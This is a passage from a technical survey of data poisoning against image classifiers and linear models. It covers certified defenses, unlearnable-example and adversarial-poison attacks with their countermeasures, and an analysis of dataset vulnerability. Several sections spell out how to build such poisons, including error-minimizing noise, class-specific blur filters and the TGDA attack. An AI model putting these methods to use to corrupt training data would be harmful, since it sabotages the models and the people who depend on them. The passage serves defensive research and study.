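Suppose an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 MNIST images, and each model trains on 100 randomly drawn images. The chance that a sample contains no altered image is

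$$\left(1 - \frac{100}{60{,}000}\right)^{100} \approx 0.846.$$

About 15.4% of samples contain poison. In the worst case, every model trained on one of them switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up. This reduces the lead by 30.7 percentage points, so any prediction with a larger lead is safe.

This calculation applies to a vote over every possible sample, which is infeasible. Jia and colleagues instead estimated the vote shares from 1,000 trained models and allowed for sampling error. Their certificates for the 10,000 test images are all correct with 99.9% confidence, whereas DPA's certificates are certain. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, point out that the risk of a wrong certificate grows as a service receives new inputs.

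On MNIST, bagging certified 91.1% of the test images against 100 changes of any kind. According to Wang and colleagues, DPA with 1,200 parts certified 92.1% against 100 insertions or deletions and 86.5% against 200. The second figure applies to 100 altered images, because DPA counts each alteration as two changes. On CIFAR-10, DPA certified about 46% of images against 10 changes and 34% against 20, if the owner picks the better number of parts for each. Bagging certified less than 40% against 10 changes and less than 25% against 20.

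Jia and colleagues significantly improved their CIFAR-10 results by giving each model features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. The models needed fewer examples to become accurate. But the guarantee no longer covers the whole pipeline, because it assumes that nobody poisoned ImageNet or the network trained on it.

### Using each example several times

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation improves DPA's certificates by using each example to train several models. Instead of splitting the data into 50 parts, the owner might split it into 200 and train 200 models, each on four parts. Each model still trains on 2% of the data, and each image still appears in the training data of 2% of the models.

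The advantage comes from knowing how those models vote. DPA's formula treats every poisoned image as if it reaches a model that votes for the leading class. In Finite Aggregation, an image might reach four models, of which three vote "cat" and one already votes "dog". The attacker can then move at most three votes from cat to dog, which reduces the lead by 6 votes out of 200, or 3%. DPA's formula would subtract 2 votes out of 50, or 4%.

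The table shows the share of test images that each method classified correctly and certified. Finite Aggregation used each image 32 times, or 16 times in the tests with 250 parts:

| Dataset | k | Insertions or deletions | DPA | Finite Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 100 | 92.1% | 93.0% |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% |
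| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 50 | 13.6% | 15.8% |

Accuracy without poison hardly changed, but the improvement takes much more computation. For the CIFAR-10 result with k = 50, the owner has to train 1,600 networks instead of 50 and run all of them for every prediction.

### How little error-generic poison the vote can certify against

These certificates cover much less poison than researchers used to test the outlier filters. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, even if all 250 models agree on every image, an attacker can force a tie by inserting one image into each of 125 parts, and one more image removes the last guarantee. That is a poisoning rate of 0.25%, compared with 3% in the tests by Koh, Steinhardt and Liang. The attacker can also choose which parts to poison, because raising one pixel value by one unit moves an image to the next part.

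In practice the votes are far from unanimous. With 50 inserted images (0.1%), DPA with 250 parts guarantees only 13.6% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. Any guarantee against 3% poison (1,500 images) would require about 3,000 parts of some 17 images each, fewer than two per class. MNIST is easier, but even there the guarantee with 3,000 parts covers at most 1,500 changes, or 2.5%.

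An attack that exceeds the certificate won't necessarily succeed. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) states that these numbers assume an attacker who changes one training example fully controls the model trained on it. For most models trained on 200 images, one bad image probably wouldn't give the attacker control of every answer. The actual damage from 0.25% poison could therefore be small, but the certificates can't confirm this, and Chen and colleagues say that researchers commonly test certified defenses only on clean data.

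### One poisoned dataset against all inputs

Certifying each input separately also overestimates what an error-generic attacker can do. It allows the attacker to choose different poison for every test image, as Levine and Feizi acknowledge, but a real attacker has to commit to one poisoned dataset.

Suppose three models vote on the class of each of three images, and each model is wrong about a different image. Every image then gets two correct votes and one wrong vote, so an attacker can overturn any one prediction by controlling a model that was right about that image. None of the three predictions has a certificate against a single poisoned example. But whichever model the attacker controls was already wrong about one image, which the other two models still classify correctly. The attacker can therefore overturn at most two of the three predictions at once, which guarantees an accuracy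 of at least one in three.

A collective certificate gives an upper limit on how many test predictions an attacker can change with the same poison. Chen and colleagues give each model a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker reaches it, limit the number of reached models to the attacker's budget, and search for the choice that changes the most predictions. An exact search takes too long on large test sets, so they split the test images into small groups, find the worst case for each group and add up the results. The total somewhat overestimates the damage because the calculation allows different poison for each group, but it is still a valid upper limit.

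With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts and about 12 insertions, guaranteed accuracy rose from 38.8% with separate certificates to 43.4% with a collective one. With 100 parts and 25 insertions, it rose from 23.2% to 26.4%. Collective certificates are the right measure for error-generic poisoning and don't reduce accuracy, but they can't help once the attacker reaches more than half of the models.

Chen and colleagues also found that how the owner divides the data matters more than how they count. When they drew 50 fixed samples at random instead of using a hash, some images landed in several samples. An attacker who altered those images could affect many models at once, and five changes were enough to leave no guarantee on CIFAR-10. With hashing, the guaranteed accuracy under five changes was 61%.

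### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The researchers who proposed Finite Aggregation also asked whether any defense could do much better. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, relate the answer to how much clean data a task requires. Let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which any reasonable learner can predict a given input accurately. The conjecture is that with N training examples, no defense can tolerate more than about

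$$\frac{N}{n}$$

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Beyond that, an attacker who knows how the clean data are distributed, and can both insert and remove examples, can reduce the learner to guessing on that input.

Intuitively, if one in every n examples is poisoned, a random batch of n examples will contain about one poisoned example. A learner that needs the whole batch therefore can't rely on the batch being clean.

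Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks. One is pure memorization, in which every input has its own unrelated label. If there are 1,000 equally common inputs, a learner needs roughly 1,000 examples to have a good chance of seeing a particular one. In a dataset of 50,000, that input appears about 50 times, and the attacker only has to change those 50 examples. The other two are matching groups of similar inputs to their class names, and separating classes that form round clouds of points.

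If the conjecture is true, tasks that take more examples to learn can tolerate a smaller share of poison. A task that needs 100 examples might tolerate poison in about one example in a hundred, while a task that needs 10,000 might tolerate only one in ten thousand. Collecting more data raises the number of poisoned examples that a defense can tolerate, but not their share. DPA would also be close to the best possible defense, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

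Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's models with better data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as many images for the same accuracy, so the owner could split the data into twice as many parts. At similar certified accuracy, DPA could tolerate roughly twice as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on a dataset of German traffic signs.

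However, the conjecture concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture therefore overestimates the power of indiscriminate attacks, because the poison needed for one input may do nothing to another. In the memorization task, changing 50 examples ruins one input out of 1,000, which raises the overall error by only 0.1 percentage points. To ruin a tenth of the inputs, the attacker would have to change 5,000 examples, or a tenth of the dataset.

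### Following the poison through training

A defender can avoid splitting the data by calculating how far poison could move the parameters during ordinary training. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), Sosnin and colleagues bound the full set of parameters that training could reach under any permitted attack. The idea is to keep a range for every parameter instead of a single value:

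1. Start from the known initial parameters.
2. At each training step, work out the lowest and highest gradient that any permitted poison could produce, given the current ranges.
3. Update the ranges so that they include every possible result of the step.
4. After the last step, calculate the worst error of any model within the final ranges.

The method works with standard training algorithms and accounts for an attacker who can alter a limited number of examples in any way. Because it covers every model the attacker could produce, it can limit overall error as well as changes to a single prediction.

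The calculated parameter ranges can grow much faster than the real effect of the poison. Suppose a model learns an average by moving 10% of the way toward it at each step. Any initial difference between two training runs then shrinks by 10% per step. In this example, a higher parameter always has a higher gradient, but simple interval arithmetic combines the highest parameter with the lowest gradient, so the calculated range grows by 10% per step. After 50 steps, the range is about 117 times its initial width, while the real difference has shrunk to 0.5% of its initial size.

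*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the approach to removing the influence of deleted data and protecting the privacy of individual examples. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) looks for exact answers using optimization over both whole-number and continuous variables.

Differential privacy can also certify overall error. It adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the result. Ma and co-authors used it in 2019 to bound a model's expected accuracy under poisoning. When Jia and colleagues tested that bound on MNIST-1-7, it guaranteed nothing against 50 poisoned examples, while bagging certified 97% of test images. Rose and Oprea mention newer work that calculates the effect of the noise more precisely in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

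Other recent certificates protect individual predictions. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves DPA's guarantee against label flips by examining the models instead of assuming that one flip changes a vote. In the 32–14 example, the attacker has to change ten votes. If changing each vote takes three flipped labels, the attacker needs 30 flips, and the certificate rises from 9 to 29. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partition voting to networks of linked items and assigns each link or label to one part.

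*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that partition voting also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. Rose and Oprea drop that condition and let the attacker alter the test input. Their method trains models on random samples with added noise, and the certificate sets separate limits on the number of altered examples, the changes to their features and labels, and the change to the test input. The limit on test input changes adds nothing against error-generic poisoning. The certificate assumes that the attacker can only alter existing examples, so it doesn't cover someone who uploads new ones.

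## 2021–2025: small perturbations across the whole training set

Most of the defenses described so far need mostly clean training data. From 2021 onward, several research groups studied attacks that slightly alter nearly every training image but leave the labels correct. A network trained on such images learns the added pattern instead of the content and fails on clean images. The poisoning rate has no finite value when no clean examples remain, so the percentages of altered images below are shares of the whole dataset.

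The "attacker" may be the data's owner. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed the method as privacy protection. People would add an invisible pattern to a selfie before uploading it, so that a company that scraped the photo couldn't use it to train a face recognizer. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a social media company could treat its users' photos this way, partly to keep competitors from training on them. Campaigns to spoil web text for language models have a similar motive. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) takes the model trainer's side and treats the same technique as sabotage. Below, the attacker is whoever alters the data, and the trainer is whoever wants an accurate model from it, with or without permission to use the data.

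### Why a network learns the pattern

Most of these attacks change each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which people can hardly see. A computer can easily detect such a pattern by adding up many small changes. Suppose an attacker gives each class a random pattern that raises or lowers each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8. A simple detector adds the values that the pattern raises and subtracts those it lowers. The pattern shifts the total by 8 × 3,072 = 24,576. If the values in ordinary pictures vary by about 60 around their average, the picture's content typically shifts the total by only 60 × √3,072, or about 3,300.

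Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut, because it predicts the label and is easier to learn than the content. Tao and colleagues tested one random pattern per class. Generating the patterns took about six seconds, while an earlier attack on neural networks had needed about five days. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, fell from 94.6% to 10.1%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Random noise that differs from image to image does little harm (accuracy was 90.5% in a test by Fowl and colleagues), so the damage comes from the link between pattern and label.

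A pattern shared by a whole class is also easy to remove. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*, point out that it shows up in the class's average image, so a trainer can recover and subtract it. Most later attacks therefore give each image its own pattern.

The trainer may not notice the poisoning, because validation images from the same source carry the same kind of pattern as the training images. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes networks that score nearly 100% on training and validation data but only about 10% on clean test images. The trainer can detect the problem only by testing on a clean reference set.

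Outlier removal doesn't help, because the class averages include the alterations too, and an untouched image might look like the outlier. Label correction doesn't help either, because the labels are already correct. Tao and colleagues note that even a perfect detector would leave the trainer with no data. The countermeasures therefore try to make the altered images usable.

### Error-minimizing noise and adversarial poisons

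Huang, Ma and colleagues add noise that makes each image easier to classify. If $f_w$ is the network with parameters $w$, $\delta_i$ is the noise added to image $x_i$, and ε is the largest permitted change, the attacker solves

$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(f_w(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i).$$

Both minimizations reduce the same loss, so the attacker can alternate between briefly training a network and adjusting the noise. This avoids the conflict that makes the usual nested attack so computationally demanding. The finished images have a loss close to zero, so their content provides little training signal to a new network. The noise reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 19.9%, and it also worked on three other types of network.

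Adversarial poisons use the opposite principle. Fowl and colleagues take a network trained on clean data and change each training image so that this network misclassifies it, but keep the original label. An altered image of a dog might contain faint features that the network associates with cats. A new network trained on these images learns to associate cat features with the label "dog", so it misclassifies clean images of cats as dogs.

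Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each altered image the wrong label that the first network assigned to it. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%, so the images contained useful information about the wrong class. A trainer can't use this as a defense without the first network, which the attacker trained on the clean data. A version of the attack that assigns every class a specific wrong class reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5% on the full ImageNet collection of more than a million images.

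Earlier in 2021, Huang, Ma and colleagues had reported that error-maximizing noise made separately for each image didn't stop a network from learning. They used 20 optimization steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250, which may explain part of the difference in results. A weak result for one version of an attack is therefore little evidence of what a stronger version can do.

### Adversarial training

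Researchers developed adversarial training to protect finished models from slightly altered inputs. For each image in each training step, the trainer does the following:

1. Search for the change, within a budget ε, that most increases the loss.
2. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed image.

Tao and colleagues proved that this also protects against altered training data. If the attacker moved no value by more than ε, the original image $x$ lies within ε of the poisoned image $\hat{x}$. It is therefore one of the images that the search in step 1 covers, and

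$$\ell(f_w(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{\lVert x' - \hat{x} \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_w(x'), y).$$

If the trainer's budget is at least as large as the attacker's, a model with a low worst-case loss on the poisoned data must also have a low loss on the clean data, whatever the pattern looks like. For this defense to work, training must achieve a low worst-case loss, including on new images.

Tao and colleagues also analyzed two classes that differ in one strong feature and many weak ones. Suppose the strong feature averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, and 10,000 weak features average +0.01 or −0.01, all with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses every feature is right 92% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.02 reverses its relationship to the class, and the best classifier for the poisoned data then gets only 50% of clean inputs right. Adversarial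 training with a budget of 0.02 produces a classifier that ignores the weak features, because a change of that size can reverse them. This classifier uses only the strong feature and gets 84% of clean inputs right.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 showed the same trade-off. With ordinary training, ResNet-18 scored 94.6% when trained on clean data and between 9% and 61% when trained on each of six kinds of poisoned data. With adversarial training, it scored 85.2% on clean data and between 83% and 87% on the poisoned sets. Against Fowl and colleagues' poison, adversarial training raised accuracy to 83.0%, while none of the other defenses tested, including blurring the images and mixing pairs of them, exceeded 25%.

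Accuracy can fall much more on harder tasks. Fowl and colleagues cite a network whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.1% to 47.9% with adversarial training on clean data. Training also takes far longer. With a ten-step search, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Tao and colleagues add that adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

Robust error-minimizing noise was designed to withstand adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) explains that ordinary error-minimizing noise fails against this defense because the trainer can still find changes that greatly increase the loss. The new noise keeps the loss low even after the trainer searches for such changes. In tests by Huang, Styborski and colleagues, adversarial training restored 89.3% accuracy against the older noise but only 34.5% against the new noise.

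This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attacker could change values by up to 8 and the trainer defended only against changes of up to 4. A trainer who used the full 8 would satisfy that condition again, but would probably lose more accuracy. The trainer also has to guess the attacker's limit, and some attacks aren't limited in this way. For example, adversarial training reached only 20.1% accuracy against an attack that greatly changes a single pixel in every image.

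### Grayscale and JPEG compression

In 2023, Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed Image Shortcut Squeezing, a countermeasure that takes much less compute. The trainer converts the images to grayscale, compresses them heavily with JPEG, or does both, and then trains as usual.

Grayscale conversion replaces each pixel's three color values with their weighted average. If a pattern raises red and lowers green, the changes largely cancel. JPEG compression removes fine patterns. *Shield* (2018), a paper about inputs altered at the time of use, explains that JPEG uses numbers to describe the coarse and fine variations in small blocks of a picture, then rounds those numbers. It rounds the fine ones more heavily because people notice them less. With a rounding step of 50, an original value of 203 and an altered value of 210 both become 200.

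Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested grayscale and strong JPEG compression together on CIFAR-10. The treatment restored accuracy to between 80% and 82% for error-minimizing noise, adversarial poisons and robust error-minimizing noise, which was designed to defeat adversarial training. It takes only one quick pass over the data, but it lowered accuracy with clean data from 93.9% to 82.4%, whereas adversarial training lowered it by four points in the same tests.

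On 100 ImageNet classes, with larger pictures, the treatment lowered accuracy on clean data by six points. It restored accuracy to 67.5% against robust noise, but only to 41.2% against ordinary error-minimizing noise and 24.2% against adversarial poisons. The last two tests used a fifth of the images, so part of the shortfall may come from having less data.

Compression can't remove a pattern that resembles ordinary variation in image quality. CUDA, a 2023 attack, slightly blurs the images in each class with a random filter specific to that class. The filter replaces every pixel with a weighted sum of nearby pixels, and the exact form of the blur reveals the class. A network trained on these images reached about 21.9% accuracy with or without compression.

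### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove random noise from pictures. To purify an image, the trainer adds enough noise to mask the attacker's pattern, then uses the model to remove the noise in small steps. The result looks much like the original image, but the model has redrawn the fine detail using what it learned from other pictures.

Zhu and colleagues tried purification on CIFAR-10 images that carried both poison and a watermark. It raised accuracy from 10.1% to 84.7% for error-minimizing noise and from 32.5% to 85.2% for adversarial poisons. The second starting figure was higher because the watermark had already weakened the adversarial poison. On two datasets with backdoors, accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 93% after purification, within two points of its earlier level. This suggests that purification does little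 damage, and that some of the remaining ten-point gap may come from poison it didn't remove.

Purification needs a diffusion model trained on clean, similar images. A trainer who lacks clean data for an unusual subject, such as a rare type of medical scan, may not have such a model. Purification takes considerable computation but happens only once. At 100 steps per image, purifying 50,000 images takes five million passes through the diffusion model, which is usually much larger than the classifier.

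An attacker might respond with a filter, as in the blurring attack. Added noise hides small pixel changes more easily than changes to a picture's overall sharpness, so the filter's effect may be harder to remove by purification.

### Imperfect restoration

In 2024, Huang, Styborski and colleagues published a stronger version of the filter attack. CUDA leaves pictures visibly blurred, and stronger filters protect the pictures better but make them look worse. The new attack blurs the pictures in each class with that class's own filter, then applies a second filter to try to restore the originals. The restoration is never perfect, and the remaining traces still identify the class. On a standard similarity scale where 1 means identical to the original, the new attack's pictures scored 0.78, compared with 0.56 for CUDA's.

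The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. In self-supervised training (last column), the network first learns from the images without their labels. It learns to treat cropped and recolored copies of a picture as the same, so it tends to ignore patterns that cropping or recoloring destroys.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Grayscale and JPEG | Self-supervised training |
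|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.9% | 89.6% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Error-minimizing noise | 32.5% | 89.3% | 82.1% | 88.5% |
| Robust error-minimizing noise | 18.9% | 34.5% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| Adversarial poisons | 12.5% | 85.7% | 81.1% | 75.8% |
| CUDA | 21.9% | 48.6% | 21.9% | 66.6% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.4% | 32.2% | 29.4% | 43.2% |

A trainer with a clean test set could try every method and keep the best model. That would restore at least 85% accuracy against the first three attacks but only 43% against imperfect restoration. On the 100 ImageNet classes, the best result against it was 22.1%.

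The comparison favors the filter attacks in one respect, because they don't have to keep every color value within 8 of the original. For the same reason, the theorem behind adversarial training doesn't cover them. The defenses were also general, whereas a trainer who knew about the attack could try to estimate each class's filter and reverse it. The five countermeasures in the paper's comparison don't include purification.

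### What happens when some data stays clean

All of these attacks lose most of their effect if the trainer has some clean images. Huang, Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on mixtures of clean CIFAR-10 images and images with error-minimizing noise, and compared the results with training on the clean part alone:

| Share of images altered | Accuracy with all images | Accuracy with the clean images alone |
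|---|---|---|
| 100% | 19.9% | – |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |

Imperfect restoration has the same weakness: accuracy was 85.7% when 80% of the images were altered, compared with 10.4% when all were. Fowl and colleagues got 85.3% accuracy when 10% of the data was clean and the rest contained their adversarial poisons, slightly more than the 82.3% from training on the clean images alone. An attacker who alters most of a dataset therefore does about as much harm as one who deletes those images. Collecting some clean data may be the simplest countermeasure for a trainer who fears sabotage, and Tao and colleagues recommend combining it with adversarial training.

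Altering only their own pictures may still satisfy an owner who just wants to keep those pictures from being useful. Huang, Ma and colleagues altered all the training photos of 50 people in a face dataset of more than 10,000. The trained network recognized those 50 people in 16% of clean photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. This is targeted poisoning, since it harms recognition of chosen people only. The method worked less well against a system that compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person. That system can learn which facial features matter from everyone else's photos.

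The owner also has to choose the pattern before publishing the images and can't change it in copies others have already downloaded. A trainer can keep those copies until a better countermeasure appears, so protection that works today may fail later.

### Watermarks for legitimate users

If owners publish altered data, authorized users may train on it by mistake. Zhu and colleagues propose adding a watermark that these users can detect with a secret key. In their example, a company publishes a protected driving dataset and gives approved laboratories the key, along with software that removes the poison.

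The key is a list of +1s and −1s, one for each color value in the image. The detector multiplies each value by its entry in the key and adds up the results. The watermark shifts q chosen values by a small amount $\varepsilon_w$, up where the key has +1 and down where it has −1. This raises the total by $q\varepsilon_w$, while an unmarked image gives a total that varies around zero. A third party can add the watermark after the poisoning, or the attacker can reserve the q positions for it and poison only the rest.

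Zhu and colleagues proved how large q must be for reliable detection, but the requirement is too strict for small images. With color values scaled from 0 to 1 and shifts of 8/255, even the version with a separate key for each image needs about 4,300 positions for 90% reliability if a third party adds the watermark, and about 6,100 if the attacker does. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so the guarantee can't apply. A 224 × 224 color image has about 150,000 values, which is enough for the corresponding requirements of roughly 30,000 and 6,100.

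Detection worked much better in practice than the proof requires. When the attacker reserved 1,000 positions for the mark, a marked image scored higher than an unmarked one 99.9% of the time, and error-minimizing noise still kept the model's accuracy down to 9.4%. When the attacker reserved 2,500, too few positions were left for the poison, and accuracy recovered to 88.8%.

Diffusion purification reduced detection almost to chance. Zhu and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because purification also removes most of the poison's effect, so authorized users no longer need the warning. But an owner who hoped to prove unauthorized use would lose that evidence. The scheme also depends on the attacker adding a watermark, which a saboteur has no reason to do.

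## 2022–2026: why some datasets and neural networks are hard to poison

An attacker who can add only a few percent of poisoned examples to clean data usually does far less damage than one who alters every image. The damage also varies widely between datasets. Attacks that ruin a spam filter trained on the Enron emails barely affect a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, even when the defender doesn't filter the training data.

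In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues compared datasets by running four of the strongest known attacks against undefended linear support vector machines at a poisoning rate of 3%. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, so the table gives only the best result for each. Adult is a set of census records, and Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the model's boundary. The last two columns, explained below, describe the data.

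| Dataset | Error without poison | Added error, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

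A model's error on clean data is a poor predictor of its vulnerability to poisoning. Filtered Enron has the lowest error without poison but the largest increase under attack, while Adult's error starts at 21.5% and rises only slightly.

The Dogfish figure, which the paper's text rounds up to about 9 points, is the least certain. The dataset has only 600 test images, and the attacker could see them. In one series of attacks, error reached 31.8% on the test images but only 6.5% on the clean training images. Much of the damage was therefore specific to the test set, as it may have been in the Enron experiments of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang.

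### Separation, spread and permitted range

A linear model classifies each example by the sign of its score, $w^\top x + b$, so only the example's position along the direction $w$ matters. Suya and colleagues therefore measured three quantities along that direction, using the model trained on clean data:

- **Separation** is the distance between the average scores of the two classes.
- **Spread** is the standard deviation of the scores within a class.
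- **Permitted range** is the distance between the lowest and highest scores that any allowed example could have.

Multiplying $w$ by a constant scales all three quantities equally, so only their ratios can be compared across datasets. On MNIST 1–7, the class averages are 6.25 standard deviations apart, and the gap is 23% of the permitted range. On Enron, they are 1.18 standard deviations apart, and the gap is about 1% of the permitted range. An attacker on Enron can therefore place poison across a range about a hundred times as wide as the gap between the classes.

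A one-dimensional example with two equally common classes shows how these quantities interact. The classes have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example of distance filters. The model minimizes the hinge loss, but its weight can only be +1 or −1, so poison can either shift the boundary or swap the two sides. Suya and colleagues proved that if poison can lie anywhere between −u and +u, the best attack puts it all at the two ends, with positive labels at −u and negative labels at +u.

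Here, at a 3% poisoning rate, the attacker can shift the boundary by only about 0.04, which raises the error from 2.28% to 2.31%. A larger u doesn't help the attacker, because under the hinge loss a misclassified point has the same influence on the boundary's position at any distance.

Swapping the sides does depend on u. The average clean loss is 0.20 with the correct orientation and 2.00 with the reversed one. Each poisoned point costs 1 + u under the correct orientation and nothing under the reversed one. Training therefore prefers the reversed model once

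$$0.03\,(1+u) > 2.00 - 0.20,$$

which happens when u exceeds 59. The error then jumps from about 2% to 98%. If the class means are −0.25 and +0.25 instead, reversing the model costs less, and a range of about ±15 is enough. Well-separated classes and a narrow permitted range thus protect the model together.

Real models can also change the size and direction of $w$, so they needn't fail so abruptly. Suya and colleagues tested the explanation on real data by altering MNIST 1–7. When they let poisoned pixels reach ten times the valid maximum, the added error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points, with the clean data unchanged. When they replaced many easy images with copies of images near the boundary, the added error rose to 8.1 points. The second change reduced both ratios, so it doesn't isolate the effect of class separation.

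Adult illustrates a weakness in using the ratios for forecasting. The table uses only test examples that the clean model classified correctly. Over all test examples, Adult's separation is 1.45 times its spread, not far from Enron's 1.15. According to Suya and colleagues, ratios over all examples follow the total error after poisoning, while ratios over correctly classified examples follow the error that the poison adds. A defender assessing a new dataset needs to decide which error matters before relying on either ratio.

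### What filters and better features change

Filters shrink the range permitted for poisoned points but do not move the classes. On MNIST 1–7 at a 10% poisoning rate, the distance and slab filters together cut the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0. At 3%, they roughly halved the added error on Dogfish but reduced it only from 31.9 points to 25.6 on Enron. After filtering, the gap between the classes was about the same share of the permitted range on Enron (11%) as on Dogfish (12%), but Enron's classes still overlapped much more, which probably explains why its error stayed so high.

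A defender can increase the separation between classes by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish trucks from ships in CIFAR-10, using features from different neural networks. Features from deeper networks with longer training separated the classes better, and the same attacks did less damage. Added error had a correlation of −0.98 with both separation relative to spread and separation relative to permitted range. In a stricter test, where the feature networks had not been trained on trucks or ships, the correlations weakened to −0.66 and −0.90, respectively.

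This defense requires clean feature networks, and the experiment compared only a few. It suits teams that train a small classifier on top of a trusted image model, but teams that train the image model itself need another way to protect that larger training run.

### Attacking a neural network as a leader–follower game

An attacker can calculate a linear model's single best solution in advance, but a neural network has many possible solutions, and training may reach any of them. To address this, Lu, Kamath and Yu treated poisoning as a Stackelberg game in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. In this model from economics, a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the leader is the attacker, who chooses the poison, and the follower is the defender, who trains on it.

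The game has the same nested structure as the general poisoning formula. What's new is that a second neural network produces the poison. It takes a real training image and its label as input and outputs an altered image with the same label. The attack runs as follows:

1. Train the attacker's network to reproduce ordinary images, so that its output initially looks normal.
2. Train the defender's network on clean data.
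3. Adjust the attacker's network to increase the defender's loss on separate validation images.
4. Update the defender's network 20 times on the clean and poisoned images together.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 200 passes through the data.
6. Generate the final poison and train a new defender from scratch to measure the damage.

Step 3 has to take the defender's response into account. If θ stands for the parameters of the attacker's network, $w$ for the defender's, $L$ for the validation loss and $\mathcal{L}$ for the defender's training loss, the attacker moves θ in the direction

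$$-\nabla_{\theta w}\mathcal{L}\,\left(\nabla^2_{ww}\mathcal{L}\right)^{-1}\nabla_w L.$$

The rightmost term describes which parameter changes would hurt the defender, the middle term describes how strongly training resists those changes, and the leftmost term describes how the poison can cause them. The method, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), avoids storing the huge middle matrix by using an iterative procedure that only needs the matrix's product with a few vectors.

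TGDA can produce thousands of poisoned images at once, while older attacks optimized them one by one. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, at a 3% poisoning rate, the back-gradient attack of 2017 took 2,153 hours and lowered accuracy by 0.09 points. TGDA took 75 hours and lowered it by 1.11 points, from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, TGDA lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 94.95% to 89.41%.

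At a 3% poisoning rate, only the attacks on CIFAR-10 added more than 3 percentage points of error. Logistic regression on MNIST lost 2.79 percentage points of accuracy, more than either neural network on the same data. Lu, Kamath and Yu also found that older attacks weakened as the training set grew, even at a constant poisoning rate. The back-gradient attack looked stronger on 1,000 images than on the full dataset.

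They tested four defenses against TGDA on MNIST. The loss filter removed the 3% of training examples with the highest loss. The influence filter removed the 3% with the largest estimated effect on the model. Sever, which looks for a shared direction in the gradients, also removed 3%. MaxUp, a form of strong data augmentation, created several randomly altered copies of each image and trained on the one with the highest loss. The table shows how many points of accuracy the attack still cost:

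| Defense | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 1.50 | 1.11 |
| Loss filter | 2.56 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| Influence filter | 2.45 | 1.48 | 1.10 |
| Sever | 2.13 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| MaxUp | 2.77 | 1.50 | 1.11 |

Sever recovered only 0.13 points on the convolutional network, although Lu, Kamath and Yu write that it significantly reduced the attack's effect. None of these defenses helped much, and the networks stayed accurate mainly because the attack was weak.

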